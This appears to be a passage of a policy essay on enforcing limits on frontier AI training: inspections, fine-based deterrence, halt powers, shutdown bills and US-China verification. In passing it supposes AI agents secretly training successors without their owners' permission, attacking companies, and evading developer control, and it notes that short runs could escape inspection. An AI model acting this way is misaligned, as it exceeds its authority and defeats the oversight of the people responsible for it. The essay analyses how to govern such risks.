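Scheduled audits give a company time to prepare, so inspectors must also be able to arrive with little warning. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware would make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. That seems right for a run lasting weeks, but a forty-minute run would be over before inspectors reached the building, so they would have to rely on records that the agent couldn't have changed.

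Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year of the other's nuclear facilities. Both countries stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let the inspectors return. Rahman therefore overstates the record when he writes that the two countries inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. The treaty still shows that rivals can open some of their most sensitive bases to each other for years, but also that either side can close them again when relations get worse.

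AI inspectors would also have a harder task than missile inspectors, who could check how many warheads a missile carried by looking at it. A rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing, so AI inspectors would need to secure job records and saved copies of the weights on arrival, then compare them with readings from sealed meters. Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of the sites if inspectors suspect distributed training. Evidence from one site can expose the others, but training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some of their machines.

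### What a penalty has to outweigh

A penalty deters a company that weighs costs and benefits only if

p × L > G,

where p is the probability that the enforcer detects and proves the breach, L is what the company then loses, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

If a developer's published safety framework required a two-week training pause that left 20,000 H100s idle, the pause would cost $1.2 million a day, or $16.8 million in total, at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Ignoring the pause and paying the fine for one violation would therefore be cheaper, even if California were certain to catch the company. The fine would add a third of a percent to the cost of a $300 million training run.

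The gain also includes customers and investors who might otherwise go to a competitor. The table uses a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue and a total gain of $100 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough for one violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No chance is high enough for one violation |
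| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 33% |
| US export law | Usually twice the value of the transaction | 17%, for $300 million worth of chips |

The EU's fine works better because it grows with the company's size. Export law also allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations, which affects the people who make the decision as well as the shareholders. A state could try to count many violations, but at $1 million each it would need a hundred to match the $100 million gain.

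Losing access to customers would cost far more than any of these fines. A company with $10 billion in revenue earns about $27 million a day, so four days without sales would cancel the $100 million gain. A 90-day ban would cost about $2.5 billion in revenue, enough to deter the breach even if the chance of detection were only 4%. Losing chips or cloud service has a similar effect on a company that can't train or run its models without them. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the Commerce Department put the cloud company Megaspeed and six others on its Entity List, which names organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with.

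Governments may hesitate to use such severe penalties because a ban also hurts the company's customers. A threat to cut off a model that hospitals and public agencies depend on is less believable than a threat to fine the company. A ban on buying new chips, or on using existing ones for research, would cause less disruption because the company could keep serving customers.

Automation makes deterrence harder because it increases the gain from cheating. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a competitor had fully automated its research with AI, the same pause might put the company several months behind. She proposes a rule that binds every company at once. That would remove the fear of losing ground to honest competitors, but a company that cheated would gain even more while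 the others paused. Enforcing the rule would therefore require better detection or heavier penalties than enforcing a company's own promise to pause.

Fines work differently when an agent trains a model without its owner's permission. The owner will supervise the agent better if the precautions cost less than the expected fine they prevent. A fine of $1 million could easily be enough to make the tax firm set a spending limit for its agent, even though it would barely affect a large developer.

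### Who can order a halt today

A developer can stop its own training, and a compute provider can close an account. No American law gives a federal agency general power to halt a dangerous training run, but export controls gave the Commerce Department a way to halt access to finished models in June 2026.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access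 returned the next day.

The episode shows that the government can cut off all of a model's users within hours by sending one letter, but not that it can stop training. The order didn't cover training runs, and Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept using the models for research. An export rule is also an awkward way to control training, because it regulates who can access a model rather than what the model is doing.

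The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, and can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse. These powers would take a dangerous model off the market but might not apply to one that its developer uses only for research.

### Bills on suspension and shutdown

| Proposal | Who could act | Main condition | Position in late 2026 |
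|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident involving a covered system | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised outline | Commerce Department, after notice and a hearing | A company fails to fix weak controls | No revised bill text by 26 November |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to over 50 people | Circulating among lawmakers |

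The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials.

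Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A system must also have cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At the price assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reasonable threshold. But the revenue test is a problem for in-house training, because a model still in development hasn't earned anything.

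The bill's penalties are much larger than California's, at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But even $20 million is less than a day's revenue for the company in the example, so the fine would probably work only if customers, banks and compute providers also refused to deal with a company openly defying the government.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to order a halt. Only a judge could suspend a model, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. A suspension would require a risk from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

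Requiring a judge has some merit after June, when one department made two models unavailable to everybody. Courts can issue emergency orders quickly, so the judge need not cause much delay. The damage threshold is a bigger obstacle. An agent that secretly trains its successor may pose a serious risk, but officials could rarely show that it was about to cause $1 billion in damage. Under the draft, they would have to wait for evidence that might arrive only after the weights had been copied.

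There are also alternatives to ordering a halt. Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging a company that crosses one to move its chips and staff to serving customers or making the research safer. The public would lose less than in a shutdown, and the company would lose less than if its chips sat idle. Compliance would be harder to check, though, because the same chips can be used for research and for serving customers.

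### Whether the agencies are ready

New powers are of little use without people to apply them. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, and cite an earlier Institute for Progress proposal for 184 staff. They describe both figures, which are targets rather than current levels, as minimums. They also want CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and to report directly to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

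Re-running the 60 randomly chosen segments described earlier would use about 40,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $100,000, so a hundred such checks would take about an eighth of that budget. Finding people who could recognise a misleading training record, and whom a company couldn't easily hire away, would probably be harder than funding the checks.

Fist and colleagues also propose a consortium of CAISI and AI companies to build test equipment and coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable data center". Such a site could show whether sealed meters, network taps and re-running work together before a government relies on them. This would be a good use of public money even without a treaty, because a domestic regulator needs the same tools.

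More staff would not protect an investigation from outside pressure. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, which then passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. The department says it followed proper procedure. Nearly a year passed before the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and a large training run can finish in a few weeks.

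For now, the federal government relies mainly on promises. Tam describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as part of an administration policy favouring voluntary safeguards. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An external auditor could be valuable if it had access to internal models and could publish its findings. But a company that ignores the accord breaks no law, so L in the deterrence condition is only the damage to its reputation.

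### Verification between rivals

A country that enforces strict limits on its own companies may worry that a rival will overtake it in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Mutual verification would give each government evidence that the other was keeping to an agreement.

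The United States and China have agreed on very little that would need verifying. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on their November 2024 agreement about AI in nuclear command and control. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. These arrangements could help after an incident like the Hugging Face breach in which agents from one country attacked a company in the other. They don't limit training or let either side inspect the other's data centres.

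People disagree about whether the dialogue should aim for limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and, more modestly, America's. The article objects that this treats a discussion of shared risks as an arms control negotiation. Fist and colleagues take a position in between and would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. That seems sensible, since verification takes years to develop and neither government has to promise a limit before the work begins.

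Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Rivals would most want to inspect military data centres and classified research programmes, which governments would be least willing to open. Even an honest government can't prove that it has no secret programme. Barnett suggests using satellite images, power records and supply-chain documents to check such places from outside. These could reveal a large data centre, but probably not a small research team whose agents run on a few racks.

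Distrust between the two governments is a weaker objection on its own, because governments need verification only when they don't fully trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite their hostility. Distrust does make enforcement harder, because no court can fine a major power and the remaining penalties range from trade restrictions to force. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably also be willing to punish violations abroad. This argument is less convincing if punishment risks war with a nuclear power.

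If neither government trusted the monitoring of working chips, Barnett says both could switch off or disconnect their chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. Checking that a building has no power is much easier than checking what its chips are computing. But a shutdown would also cut off services people use every day, and it would not affect undeclared chips.
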